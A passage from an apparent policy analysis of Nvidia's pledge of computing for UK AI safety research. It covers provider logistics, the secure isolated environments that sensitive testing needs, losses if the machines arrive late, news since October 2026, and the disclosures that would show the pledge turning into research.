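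Successful applicants then need accounts, storage, copies of the models they want to test and somebody to help when a job fails. Experienced groups can manage most of this themselves. A three-person charity may use its first month's allocation learning the system, so its computing hours should not start to expire as soon as it gets access.

For sensitive work, the provider also has to know who the users are, keep weakened models and attack tools on isolated machines, and prevent agents from reaching the open internet. AISI employs specialists in this, yet it took about two months after the July incident to resume most of its cyber tests. A provider could reasonably ask each university group to show that its test environment is closed before running any attacks. Approval might come faster if AISI checked one standard environment for every group to use.

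Researchers could lose part of the donation if the machines are delayed. If the first year began in October 2026 and nobody could use the machines for nine months, researchers would miss $37.5 million of computing, or 15% of the pledge, unless Nvidia carried the unused value forward. If the five years begin when the machines become available, a delay would postpone the computing but not reduce it.

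### Developments since 14 October 2026

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no report that Nvidia had named a provider, signed a contract, opened applications or awarded any computing. The latest article it found on the pledge was Carrillo's, published in Imperial's student newspaper on 22 October. One search could miss a notice on a university website, and companies rarely publicise negotiations. Seven weeks without news is also quite normal for an agreement of this size, so it is weak evidence about whether Nvidia will deliver.

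Within a week of the pledge, there was also news about the companies that might supply the computing, including reports that Microsoft had withdrawn from Loughton. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) had already reported the power problem on 3 October. Nvidia could therefore have known about it when it promised to work through British partners, and may already have planned to use other sites.

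At the Berlin conference on 21 October, Huang presented a ready-made computing centre that arrives in something like a shipping container. According to McHugh, he said it would cut the time to set up a data centre from months to days. This might help a partner that has power but no room in its buildings, though it would not have helped at Loughton, which lacked electricity.

### Signs of delivery

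Four disclosures would show outsiders whether the pledge is turning into research.

| Disclosure | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the providers under contract | A company has a duty to supply the machines | When the machines will be free |
| GPU-hours used each year, by type of chip | How much computing researchers received | Whether they used it for safety research |
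| Projects awarded, with the hours for each | Who benefits, and for what | Whether the projects used their hours |
| Papers that acknowledge the donation | The computing led to published research | Whether the research would have happened anyway |

The number of GPU-hours matters most, and Nvidia should report both the hours offered and the hours used. A dollar figure would be much less informative because it depends on which price list is used. Nine million H100-hours in a year would be worth about $35 million at the median on-demand price, well short of the promise, but $62 million at Amazon's list price.

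Nvidia should name the provider first, and there would be good reason to worry if it had not done so by the summer of 2027. A list of projects could follow within a few months, and a first account of GPU-hours a year after the machines become available. Papers will take longer, because researchers must run experiments, write them up and go through review. Even if the computing starts in early 2027, few papers are likely to appear before 2028.
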